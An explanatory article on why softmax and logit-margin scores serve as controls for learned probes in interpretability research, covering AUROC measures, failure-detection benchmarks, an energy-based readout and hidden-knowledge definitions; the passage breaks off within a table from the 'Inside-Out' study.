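# Softmax baselines as controls for learned readouts in interpretability studies

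## Learned readouts, softmax outputs and how the two are scored

A neural network that answers questions computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and then outputs a probability for each possible answer. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside such networks, often uses the activations. A researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe or learned readout, to predict some label from them. If the probe does better than the network's answers, the researcher might conclude that the probe can recover the right answer where the network gives the wrong one. A softmax baseline is a control for such claims. The researcher computes a score from the network's output probabilities on the same items, to find out how much of the probe's success was possible without using the activations.

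Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) give an example of the claim in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They sampled thirty answers to each question from a language model and selected one using a probe trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones. In some categories of question, including ones the model mostly got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points. The baselines were greedy decoding (taking the most probable token at every step), a random pick and a majority vote. None of these ranks the thirty answers by the probability the model gave to each, so the experiment doesn't show whether the output probabilities would have selected the same answers.

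### From hidden state to answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of processing stages called layers. After each layer every token has a hidden state, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers. One last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final hidden state into a logit for every possible next token. A logit is a raw score of any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

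$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a question has three candidate answers with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the softmax probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The maximum softmax probability, 0.67, serves as a measure of confidence in the top answer. The logit margin is the difference between two candidates' logits, so the first answer has a margin of 1 over the second. Adding 10 to all three logits would change neither the maximum softmax probability nor the margin.

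With only two permitted answers, YES and NO, the softmax output depends only on the margin $m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$. The network answers YES when $m$ is positive, and the probability of YES is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, write the margin as $m = u \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state and $u$ is the difference between the unembedding rows for the two answers. The margin is therefore a linear readout of a hidden state, with weights learned during the network's own training, whereas a probe's weights are trained by the researcher.

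### Fitting a probe

A linear probe multiplies each component of a hidden state by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, giving $w \cdot h + b$. A logistic function converts this sum into a number between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that the item has the label. The network stays frozen during training, while an optimiser adjusts $w$ and $b$ to bring the predictions as close as possible to the training labels. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) follows a typical procedure. It takes the hidden state at the last token of a statement, at one layer, then fits a logistic regression on 70% of each dataset and tests it on the other 30%.

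The test items have to be different from the training items because hidden states have so many components. When there are more components than training items, a linear rule can almost always separate the training items perfectly, even if their labels are random.

A random split sometimes doesn't separate the test items from the training data well enough. Villuri and colleagues used logic problems built on 30 proof structures, each written out in 20 topics, so a random split would have put close relatives of every test item into the training set. Instead, they trained on 29 structures and tested on the remaining one, repeating this until each structure had been tested once. In each round, they chose the layer using only the training structures. Trying every layer on the test items and reporting the best one inflates the reported score.

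A structural readout needs no fitting because it applies a fixed rule to a network's internal quantities. Cacioli (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, studied one for image classifiers that work by reducing an internal error called energy. The readout fixes each of ten candidate classes at the output in turn, lets the network settle, and selects the class with the lowest energy. The softmax comparison also applies to structural readouts.

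### Predicting a property of the input, or the network's own success

Researchers in this area train probes for two different jobs and often describe both as detecting truth. In one, the probe predicts a property of the input, such as whether "The city of Paris is in France" is true, and the labels are the same for every network. In the other, the probe predicts whether the network's own answer is correct. Orgad and colleagues define these labels by asking the network a question and marking its response 1 or 0 against the reference answer. The labels are specific to that network, and a stronger network would get different ones on the same questions. *No Answer Needed* (2025) draws the same distinction, and its probes predict correctness from activations computed before the network starts its answer.

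Which output score is a fair baseline for a probe depends on the probe's task. Suppose a network assigns a TRUE-minus-FALSE margin of +3 to a true statement and −3 to a false one. Both answers are right, and the signed margin separates the statements perfectly. The maximum softmax probability is 0.95 for both, because it measures how confident the network is, whichever way it answers. It is therefore nearly useless here for sorting true statements from false ones, and outperforming it is a low bar for a truth probe. The fair baseline for that task is the signed margin. Maximum softmax probability is the fair baseline when the task is to predict which of the network's answers to trust.

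A probe that labels items correctly may be tracking something other than correctness. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models of up to 14 billion parameters answer questions and then judge their own answers in a separate prompt. The judgement and the truth usually agree, so a probe trained on correctness could be tracking either. Lu therefore examined cases where they clearly disagreed, using directions fitted only on correctness labels in one subject (mathematics or film trivia) and tested on the other. In all eight comparisons, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Lu took the judgement from the model's Yes and No probabilities, so it is also an output score, and a probe that tracks it may be recovering information that could be obtained with a second prompt.

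### Accuracy and two kinds of AUROC

Accuracy is the share of items on which a readout's answer matches the label. A decision threshold turns a graded score into an answer, which is YES if the score is at or above the threshold and NO if it is below.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no such choice. The curve plots the share of positive items above a threshold against the share of negative items above it, as the threshold varies across its whole range. The area equals the chance that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random ranking gives 0.5. One can compute AUROC by counting pairs, and *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the number of correctly ordered pairs divided by the number of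 possible pairs.

Suppose a network gives five answers. Three are correct, with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two are errors, with confidence 0.7 and 0.5. Pairing each correct answer with each error makes six pairs. The correct answers at 0.9 and 0.8 rank above both errors. The one at 0.6 ranks above the error at 0.5 but below the error at 0.7. The correct answer therefore has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

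The result is a Type-2 AUROC because the two groups in this example are the network's own correct answers and its own errors. If the groups were true and false statements, the same counting would give a label AUROC. The vocabulary comes from psychology, where Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, use "type 1" for telling apart states of the world and "type 2" for telling apart one's own right and wrong responses. Machine-learning papers often call both "AUC", and Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, warn that the type 2 version is not the usual one.

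Type-2 AUROC does not measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rate. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, imagines a model that reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time. A second model is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when right and 60% when wrong, so it is overconfident on average. The second model has a Type-2 AUROC of 1, while the first, though perfectly calibrated, scores 0.5 because its right and wrong answers all tie in confidence.

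Type-2 AUROC also can't be computed for a model that makes no errors. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), four of five GPT-family models had Type-2 AUROCs between 0.644 and 0.919. The fifth, gpt-5.5, made no mistakes on the forced-choice questions, so it had no score.

When researchers compare a probe with a softmax baseline, they normally score each readout against its own set of errors, which complicates the comparison. In Cacioli's image classifiers with standard training, the softmax output was correct on 78.5% of images and had a Type-2 AUROC of 0.842, while the energy readout was correct on 69.2% and had a Type-2 AUROC of 0.760. Subtracting the baseline from the readout gives an accuracy gap of −9.3 points and a discrimination gap of −0.082.

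### What the threshold does

The same five numbers can also be scores for statements, with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 belonging to true statements and 0.7 and 0.5 to false ones. With the threshold at 0.55, four of the five classifications are right. Moving it to 0.95 makes every answer NO, and accuracy falls to 40%. The label AUROC is 0.83 at both thresholds because the order of the scores doesn't change.

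Villuri and colleagues found that this effect accounts for most of the apparent gap between probe and answer in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Each of their 1,200 trials gave the model a set of premises and a candidate conclusion. The model answered YES every time, although only half the conclusions followed from the premises. The other half each differed from a valid conclusion by a single edit in meaning.

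| Readout of Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy | Label AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Emitted answer | 50.0% | 0.500 |
| Logit margin, threshold at 0 | 50.0% | 0.887 |
| Logit margin, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 0.887 |
| Linear probe | 89.8% | 0.964 |

The probe is 40 points more accurate than the emitted answer, but its label AUROC is only about 0.08 higher than the margin's. Every margin was positive, so a threshold at 0 turned all of them into YES, although valid conclusions mostly had larger margins than invalid ones. Moving the threshold to about 2.9, a value fitted on other proof structures, recovered 31 points of accuracy without using hidden states. The probe still ranks conclusions better than the margin does, and any claim that the model holds information its outputs don't show has to rest on that difference.

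Type-2 AUROC does not depend on the cutoff between high and low confidence, but it does depend on the threshold that produces the answers, because that threshold determines which answers are errors. As long as the model answers YES to everything, an answer is correct exactly when the conclusion is valid, so the margin's Type-2 AUROC equals its label AUROC, 0.887. Once the threshold moves and some answers become NO, the sets of right and wrong answers change, and the two measures are no longer equal.

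### Control tasks and the softmax control

The best-known control in probing research addresses a different concern, which is whether a successful probe has found structure in the representation or merely learned the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising which word goes with which tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On one layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer had nearly the same accuracy on the real tags, 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was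 only 4.5.

Researchers still use the method, sometimes with AUROC instead of accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares probes with copies trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position in a reasoning chain, and all 50 probes in its main analysis beat their controls. Critics question whether random labels guarantee that the representation contributes nothing to success on the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe tested, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

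A probe can pass a control task without finding anything beyond the softmax output. Since the margin is a linear function of the final hidden state, a linear probe on that state could learn the weights $u$ and reproduce the margin exactly. Such a probe could still do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. Researchers use a control task to check whether the probe itself learned the task, so they need a separate softmax control to check whether it found anything beyond the output. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. Most of the scores were above chance, which looked like evidence for a general truth signal, but little of the advantage remained after they subtracted the score of their best logit-based baseline.

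The use of maximum softmax probability as a standard baseline goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). The paper proposed it as a simple way to detect when a classifier had made a mistake or received an input unlike its training data, and as the baseline for later methods to beat. It ranked correct classifications above errors with an AUROC of 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on a set of photographs in ten classes and 0.87 on a set in a hundred classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not recommend taking the probabilities literally. Their digit classifier gave its wrong answers an average probability of 86%, which was far too high, but its right answers usually scored higher. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu wrote in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) that studies of uncertainty "invariably"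 used softmax confidence as a baseline.

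## Why softmax is hard to beat

Researchers later proposed many alternatives to maximum softmax probability. In 2022, two groups tested large collections of them on image classifiers, and neither found one that consistently beat softmax.

### Two benchmarks from 2022

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared confidence scores from four research fields that had mostly tested their methods separately. They computed twelve scores on convolutional networks and nine on vision transformers, using six data sets that included house numbers, wildlife photographs and tissue slides. The tests covered ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and images from classes absent from training. A softmax score was the best or close to the best everywhere except on the absent classes. Sometimes that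 score came from an average over 50 passes, each with some of the network's units switched off at random, rather than from a single pass.

The method in this benchmark that most resembles a probe is ConfidNet. It is a small network that takes a trained classifier's last internal representation and predicts the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. These are the Type-2 AUROCs on ordinary test images, for the convolutional networks:

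| Data set | Maximum softmax probability | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife) | 0.891 | 0.708 |
| BREEDS (ImageNet photographs) | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| CAMELYON-17 (tissue slides) | 0.892 | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 0.874 | 0.889 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.937 | 0.942 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.929 | 0.929 |

ConfidNet matched or beat softmax on five of the six data sets and lost by 0.183 on the other, so internal readouts do not always lose to softmax. A researcher who tested only one data set could have been misled. ConfidNet clearly won on tissue slides, but anyone who had tested it only on wildlife would have given up on it. The CIFAR-100 comparison is not clean because the softmax scores came from a more accurate classifier (75.1% against 73.3%).

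Accuracy matters because each method's Type-2 AUROC depends on its own set of errors. Jaeger and colleagues therefore preferred the area under the risk-coverage curve. To compute it, one rejects the least confident answers one at a time, records the error rate among the remaining answers after each rejection, and averages these error rates. On both CIFAR data sets, ConfidNet had a slightly higher AUROC than the softmax average over 50 passes. But averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and it scored better on the area under the risk-coverage curve, which depends on both accuracy and how well confidence separates correct answers from errors.

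Several of the same researchers later pointed out, in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), that this measure gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. If 1,000 answers are ranked from most to least confident, an error in first place adds about eleven times as much to the area as an error in 500th place, because it still counts when only the few most confident answers remain. Their replacement divides the number of errors by the total number of answers instead of the number remaining, which reduces the ratio to about two. This change substantially altered the ranking of methods on five of six data sets, so the exact order of methods in the 2022 benchmark is not very secure. The AUROCs in the table don't depend on this choice.

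The exception for classes absent from training has two causes. When the researchers mixed images from other classes into the CIFAR-100 test, the largest logit reached an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.843 for softmax. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so it doesn't change when they all fall by the same amount. But the largest logit is also an output score, so its success isn't evidence for reading hidden states. The transformer trained on house numbers provides stronger evidence for internal readouts. A distance computed from its internal representations scored 0.973 when the test included digits absent from training, against 0.938 for softmax. On ordinary test images, the same distance scored 0.864, below softmax's 0.902.

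Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make softmax look worse than it is. At the usual 32-bit precision, a computer rounds the probability of a very confident answer to exactly 1, so many answers tie and can't be ranked against each other. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, moving to 64-bit precision raised the AUROC of softmax from 0.859 to 0.949. A rival score could therefore appear 0.09 better than softmax only because of rounding.

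In the other benchmark, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical image data sets, including chest X-rays, retinal photographs and breast ultrasound scans. They trained most models five times with different random seeds. They gave every model the same architecture and form of regularisation (a constraint on training that limits overfitting), because either can change how well confidence tracks errors. They judged scores mainly by AUROC, which they preferred to risk-coverage curves because it doesn't reward a method merely for making the classifier more accurate.

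None of the nine methods beat softmax consistently. TrustScore, for example, uses the network's internal representations to compare an image's distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class with its distance to the nearest example of any other class. It did well on some data sets but much worse than softmax on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the representations separated the classes less clearly. The overall result was the same on two further architectures, although the researchers left ConfidNet and two other compute-heavy methods out of that check. The ultrasound data set had only 780 images, a fifth of them for testing, so a modest advantage there would have been hard to detect.

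### When another score adds information

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested an alternative to softmax confidence based on the idea that a trustworthy prediction should survive small changes to the image. They rotated each image by two degrees, changed its brightness and contrast, added faint noise, blurred it and compressed it. Their consistency score combines how often the predicted class stayed the same with how little the confidence changed. On convolutional networks with frozen pretrained layers, it detected errors with an AUROC of 0.819, against 0.876 for maximum softmax probability, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Its average AUROC was also lower than that of maximum softmax probability for transformers and for networks trained end to end on the test's own classes.

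The explanation starts from what a change of prediction requires. Let $\gamma$ be the difference between the two largest logits on the original image, and let $\Delta$ be the vector of changes that a perturbation makes to the logits. Kalita and Singh prove that the predicted class can change only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

The original output already contains $\gamma$, so a consistency score can add information only through the changes $\Delta$. If, among images with identical logits, $\Delta$ has the same distribution whether the prediction is right or wrong, then no score that combines the logits with the consistency measurements can have a higher AUROC than the best score built from the logits alone.

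To test this condition, they sorted images into groups with similar margins and checked whether smaller changes in the logits went with correct predictions within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance. Images with small margins change class most easily, and ranking by margin already marks them as doubtful.

Consistency did add information when something had distorted the output. On photographs with added noise, it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blurring removes part of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably came from the noise. Consistency also separated clean images from images with tiny alterations designed to cause errors, with an AUROC of 0.83. Maximum softmax probability scored 0.37 on the same task, which is worse than chance, because the alterations made the network more confident.

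These gains are fragile. Combining consistency with confidence raised the AUROC under noise by 0.13 when the researchers fitted the combination on labelled examples of the same corruption, but by only 0.002 when they fitted it on other families of corruption. An attacker who also tried to keep the prediction stable could evade detection, although few of those attacks changed the prediction. On clean images, the only related score that beat softmax was the network's average confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image (0.939 against 0.920), which uses only the network's outputs.

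### Why a probe on the final hidden state should win slightly

A probe can rank items better than the best possible output score only if the hidden state carries information about the label among items with identical logits. Beating a particular output score is easier. Maximum softmax probability, for example, reduces the logits to one number and may discard some of their information about the label.

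With two permitted answers, the margin $u \cdot h$ is a linear function of the final hidden state $h$, so it is itself one of the linear probes a researcher could choose. With unlimited data, the linear probe with the highest label AUROC therefore ranks items at least as well as the margin does.

Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, minimises log loss rather than maximising AUROC. Log loss is a penalty that grows as the probability given to the true label falls. With unlimited data, the probe's log loss can't be worse than that of the margin with a fitted scale and threshold, but its AUROC could be slightly worse if the logistic formula fits the data badly.

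The probe should normally do slightly better than the margin, which could match it only if $u$ were exactly the best direction. The network learned $u$ while predicting words in all kinds of text, whereas the probe's weights are fitted to the labels of a single task.

Suppose the hidden state has 1,000 components. One carries evidence about the label: its standard deviation is 1, and it averages 1 higher on positive items than on negative ones. Another reflects the topic, has a standard deviation of 0.5 and is unrelated to the label. The margin is the sum of these two. The other 998 components are random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the margin ignores them. If all the components are independent and normally distributed, the label AUROCs are as follows:

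| Readout | Labelled training items | Label AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | none | 0.736 |
| Best linear probe | unlimited | 0.760 |
| Fitted probe | 100,000 | 0.756 |
| Fitted probe | 1,000 | 0.624 |

The best probe beats the margin by 0.024 because it leaves out the topic. Both rely on the same component, so the probe adds no second source of evidence. A gain of this size shows that a better weighting exists, which is a far weaker claim than that the network contains an answer its output doesn't reflect.

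### Finite data and middle layers

The lower rows of the table show how a shortage of data can reverse the result. The fitted probe weights each component by the difference between its averages on positive and negative training items, with equal numbers of each. The true difference is zero for the 998 noise components, but chance variation in the training items gives them nonzero weights. With 1,000 training items, each of these weights is typically about 0.06 in size, compared with a correct weight of 1 for the evidence. Together, the noise components add more variation to the score than the evidence does. The margin avoids this problem because the researcher doesn't fit its weights.

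If a linear probe on the final hidden state loses to the margin, the likely causes are too few training items, poor regularisation or a difference between the training and test data. The hidden state can't be the cause, because the weights $u$ were available to the probe.

None of this carries over to a linear probe on a middle layer. Later layers transform the state nonlinearly and bring in information from other tokens. The margin is therefore generally not a linear function of one token's middle-layer state, and it may depend on information that state doesn't contain. Linear probes on that layer generally can't compute the margin, and even the best of them may rank worse than it does. The best probe may also rank much better, if later layers blur or discard information about the label. An unrestricted readout of every token's state in a middle layer could always do at least as well as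 the output, because those states determine the output, but this isn't guaranteed for a linear probe on one token.

The argument also fails for a linear probe that predicts whether the network's own answer is correct. In a two-answer task, confidence depends on the absolute value of the margin. A linear function of the hidden state cannot reproduce this V-shaped relation, so the probe could perform worse than maximum softmax probability even on the final layer and with unlimited data.

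The image benchmarks probably overstate how hard softmax is to beat in a language model. An image classifier learns its output weights from the same kind of labels it is tested on, so new weights have little left to correct. A language model that answers YES or NO about logical validity may never have trained on that question, so $u$ may be further from the best direction.

### The K-way energy probe

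A structural readout has no fitted weights, so it cannot benefit from the labels or overfit them. Whether it can beat softmax depends on what its rule computes, which we can sometimes work out in advance. In *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax*, Cacioli (2026) tried to do this for the energy readout, which compares $K$ candidate classes.

The readout works on predictive coding networks, which have two sets of weights. An encoder computes each layer's values from the layer below, starting with the image. A generator works in the opposite direction and predicts each layer's values from the layer above. The energy measures how badly these predictions fit, plus the cross-entropy (CE) between the output and a target class:

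$$E(x,z,y) = \sum_{l=1}^{3} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\lVert z_l - g_l(z_{l+1}) \rVert^2} + \mathrm{CE}(z_4, y)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $z_l$ the values at layer $l$, $g_l$ the generator's prediction of them, and $y$ the target. The bar denotes an average over the elements of a layer. The top layer, $z_4$, is the output.

To test a candidate class $k$, the probe replaces the output with a code $y_k$ that has a 1 for that class and a 0 for the other nine. It resets the lower layers to the encoder's values, lets them adjust for 13 steps to reduce the energy, and records the result as $E_k$. It repeats this for all ten classes and selects the one with the lowest energy. Its confidence is the difference between the lowest and second-lowest energies. Because the energy depends on every layer, it seems to contain more information than the softmax output.

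Cacioli argues that the appearance is misleading, on five assumptions:

1. The energy has the form above, with cross-entropy at the output.
2. The output stays fixed at the candidate's code while the lower layers adjust.
3. The adjustment barely moves the lower layers from the encoder's values.
4. The generator's prediction from a given code is always the same.
5. The generator and encoder agree about the correct class: the generator's prediction from its code is much closer to the encoder's values than predictions from other codes are.

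Measurements supported the third assumption. Over the 13 steps the energy fell only from 25.09 to 25.07. If all five hold, the energy splits approximately into three parts:

$$E_k(x) \approx -\log p_k(x) + R_k(x) + C(x)$$

The first part is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability $p_k$ that the encoder's ordinary output gives to class $k$. The residual $R_k$ comes mainly from prediction errors in the lower layers. $C$ is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probe subtracts one energy from another. This leaves

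$$E_{(2)} - E_{(1)} \approx \bigl[\log p_{(1)} - \log p_{(2)}\bigr] + \bigl[R_{(2)} - R_{(1)}\bigr]$$

where (1) marks the class with the lowest energy and (2) the class with the next lowest. The first bracket is a log-softmax margin. The second is a difference between residuals, and nothing in training pushes it to be larger when the answer is right.

If a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the negative logarithms are about 0.4, 1.4 and 2.4. Without residuals, the probe would choose the first class with a confidence of 1. A residual of −1.2 for the second class alone would lower its energy to 0.2, so the probe would choose that class instead, with a confidence of only 0.2. If residuals like this are unrelated to the truth, they will usually make both the answers and the confidence worse.

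With more than two classes, the log-softmax margin and the usual softmax confidence don't always rank items in the same order, although Cacioli describes the margin as a monotone function of the confidence. The experiments used the difference between the two largest probabilities as the baseline, whereas the log-softmax margin depends on their ratio. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.25 have a larger difference but a smaller ratio than 0.30 and 0.10. The probe and the baseline could therefore rank some images differently even without residuals.

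### Where the link to softmax comes from

The cross-entropy term in the energy uses softmax but does not affect the comparison. Once the probe has fixed the output at $y_k$, this term compares the code with itself. The softmax of a code with one 1 and nine 0s gives the chosen class a probability of $e/(e+9)$, or 0.23, so the term is about 1.46 for every class and every image, and it cancels with the other constants.

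The link therefore has to come from the prediction error in the layer just below the output. This error is the distance between the encoder's values for the image and the generator's prediction from $y_k$. Under the fifth assumption, this error is small for the correct class. Cacioli then treats the squared distance as the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, assumes that all classes are equally common, and applies Bayes' rule to get a probability for each class. Finally, Cacioli equates this probability with the encoder's softmax output.

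The derivation relies heavily on the assumption that the encoder and generator agree. A generator could fit the correct class best on nearly every image and still produce distances that don't match $-\log p_k$, particularly on the doubtful images that determine an AUROC. Cacioli doesn't derive this agreement from the training procedure, and concedes that a reviewer could fairly object that it assumes the conclusion. The derivation is best read as a reason to expect the probe to resemble softmax, an expectation the experiments then had to test.

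### The single-seed experiments

All the experiments used small networks, CIFAR-10 photographs, one random seed and the first 1,280 test images. The probe had a lower Type-2 AUROC than softmax on every network:

| Network | Energy probe | Softmax | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding, 25 epochs | 0.766 | 0.871 | −0.105 |
| Predictive coding, noise added during training, 10 epochs | 0.753 | 0.829 | −0.076 |
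| The same, with weight updates averaged over ten noisy states | 0.754 | 0.831 | −0.077 |
| Ordinary backpropagation with an added decoder, 5 epochs | 0.767 | 0.777 | −0.009 |

On the standard network, longer training didn't close the gap, which was 0.155 after five epochs (passes through the training images), 0.066 after ten and 0.105 after 25. The probe also chose different classes from softmax on some images, and its accuracy after 25 epochs was 69.9%, compared with 78.2% for softmax. Adding noise when the probe ran made the probe worse.

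The network in the last row tests the alignment assumption most directly. Cacioli trained an ordinary classifier, froze it, then trained a separate decoder, in place of the generator, to reconstruct the classifier's internal values from the layers above. The probe and softmax now had nearly the same accuracy (71.1% and 71.2%) as well as nearly the same AUROC, as the derivation predicts when the generator matches the encoder well.

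But the probe's AUROC was almost identical on this network and on the standard one, at 0.767 and 0.766. The gap was smaller because softmax scored 0.777 instead of 0.871. The two networks had also trained for different lengths of time. When Cacioli trained the ordinary classifier for 25 epochs, its softmax AUROC rose to 0.853. The table has no decoder result for that longer training, so it's unclear whether the probe would have improved as much. Two scores can also have similar AUROCs but rank the images differently. A closer test would compare the energy margin with the log-softmax margin image by image.

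With 1,280 images, the standard error of each AUROC is roughly 0.01. The choice of test images could therefore explain the gap of 0.009, but the gap of 0.105 is far too large for that. The standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, which can't be estimated from one seed, but in Cacioli's ten-seed follow-up the gap on the standard network was negative for every seed.

Cacioli presents the work as a negative result with an explanation and explicitly disclaims a formal upper bound. A residual that training doesn't push to track correctness might still happen to track it, and the probe could then beat softmax. Ruling this out would take a further condition on the residual, such as that it averages zero for both right and wrong answers and behaves like independent noise. In the project's code repository, however, Cacioli describes the whole class of structural probes on these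 networks as "bounded above by softmax on the same network" and says that the paper proves the reduction. The derivation doesn't support that broader claim, because it covers only one probe, under five assumptions and with approximations at several steps.

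## Building a strong output baseline

A probe that beats one output score may lose to another, so the choice of baseline can decide the result. A researcher needs output scores that suit the task and must give the best one the same advantages as the probe.

### The main output scores

In the table below, $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest softmax probabilities, $q$ is a question, and $a$ is an answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$.

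| Output score | Formula | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $p_{(1)}$ | Predicting whether the network picked the right answer from a fixed list |
| Top-two margin | $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ | The same task, when errors mostly involve one close rival |
| Entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ | The same task, when doubt spreads over many answers |
| Signed logit margin | $z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$ | Telling true statements from false ones |
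| Sequence likelihood | $\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$ | Ranking written answers of similar length |
| Length-normalised likelihood | $\bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})\bigr)^{1/n}$ | Ranking written answers of different lengths |
| P(True) | $e^{z_{\text{True}}}/(e^{z_{\text{True}}}+e^{z_{\text{False}}})$ | Judging a proposed answer, whoever wrote it |

With only two possible answers, maximum softmax probability, the top-two margin and entropy all rank items in the same order (entropy in reverse, since higher entropy means more uncertainty). With three or more, they can disagree. For example, probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 have a higher maximum and a larger margin than 0.55, 0.45 and 0.00, but they also have higher entropy (0.95 against 0.69), so entropy ranks the first prediction as less certain. Theory doesn't determine which score will detect errors best, so it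 is practical to try all three on validation data, meaning labelled items used for neither training nor the final test.

When a model writes its answer freely, sequence likelihood is the product of the token probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. A one-token answer with probability 0.5 scores higher than a four-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.8, because $0.8^4$ is 0.41. Length normalisation takes the $n$-th root of the product for an answer of $n$ tokens, which gives 0.5 and 0.8 and reverses the order. But an answer can then score high even when the model is unsure of the name it gives, because several predictable words after the name raise the average.

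Average token entropy has the same problem. Ten tokens with an entropy of 0.3 each have the same average as nine tokens at 0.1 and one at 2.1, although the one uncertain token may be the one that states the fact. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, therefore combine the average entropy $\bar h$ with the largest, $h_{\max}$:

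$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{F_0(\bar h)\,F_0(h_{\max})}$$

Here $F_0(x)$ is the share of token entropies at or below $x$ in a collection of correct answers, so a high score means that the entropies are unusually high for a correct answer. The score takes a single pass through the model to compute. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, it beat the other single-pass methods that need only output probabilities, and Villani and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between it and methods that sample several answers. Average entropy alone is therefore a weak baseline for a probe. The largest entropy tends to rise with the number of tokens, though, so anyone using this score should check that it isn't just measuring length.

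P(True) requires a second prompt. The researcher shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability of "True" (or an equivalent token, such as "Yes"). If this probability is normalized over only the two permitted replies, it ranks items exactly as the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False" does. P(True) can also score answers the model would never have written.

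### Comparing the probe with the best output score

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built the strongest-baseline requirement into a definition of hidden knowledge. For each question they take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and count the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. This share, $K$, is a label AUROC within one question, except that ties count as failures. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some score that uses its internal computations satisfies

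$$\bar K(\text{internal score}) > \max_{S}\, \bar K(S) + \Delta$$

where $\bar K$ is the average over facts, $S$ ranges over all output scores, and $\Delta$ is a margin large enough to rule out chance differences.

"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked whom someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which record label represents a musician. For every question, the study sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if the model hadn't produced it, which happened for 64% of questions. A separate language model marked the answers. The internal score came from a linear probe, and the output scores were sequence likelihood, length-normalised likelihood and P(True).

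One of their examples, from Gemma-2-9B, shows how much the choice of score can matter. The question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine.

| Answer | Likelihood | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
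| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
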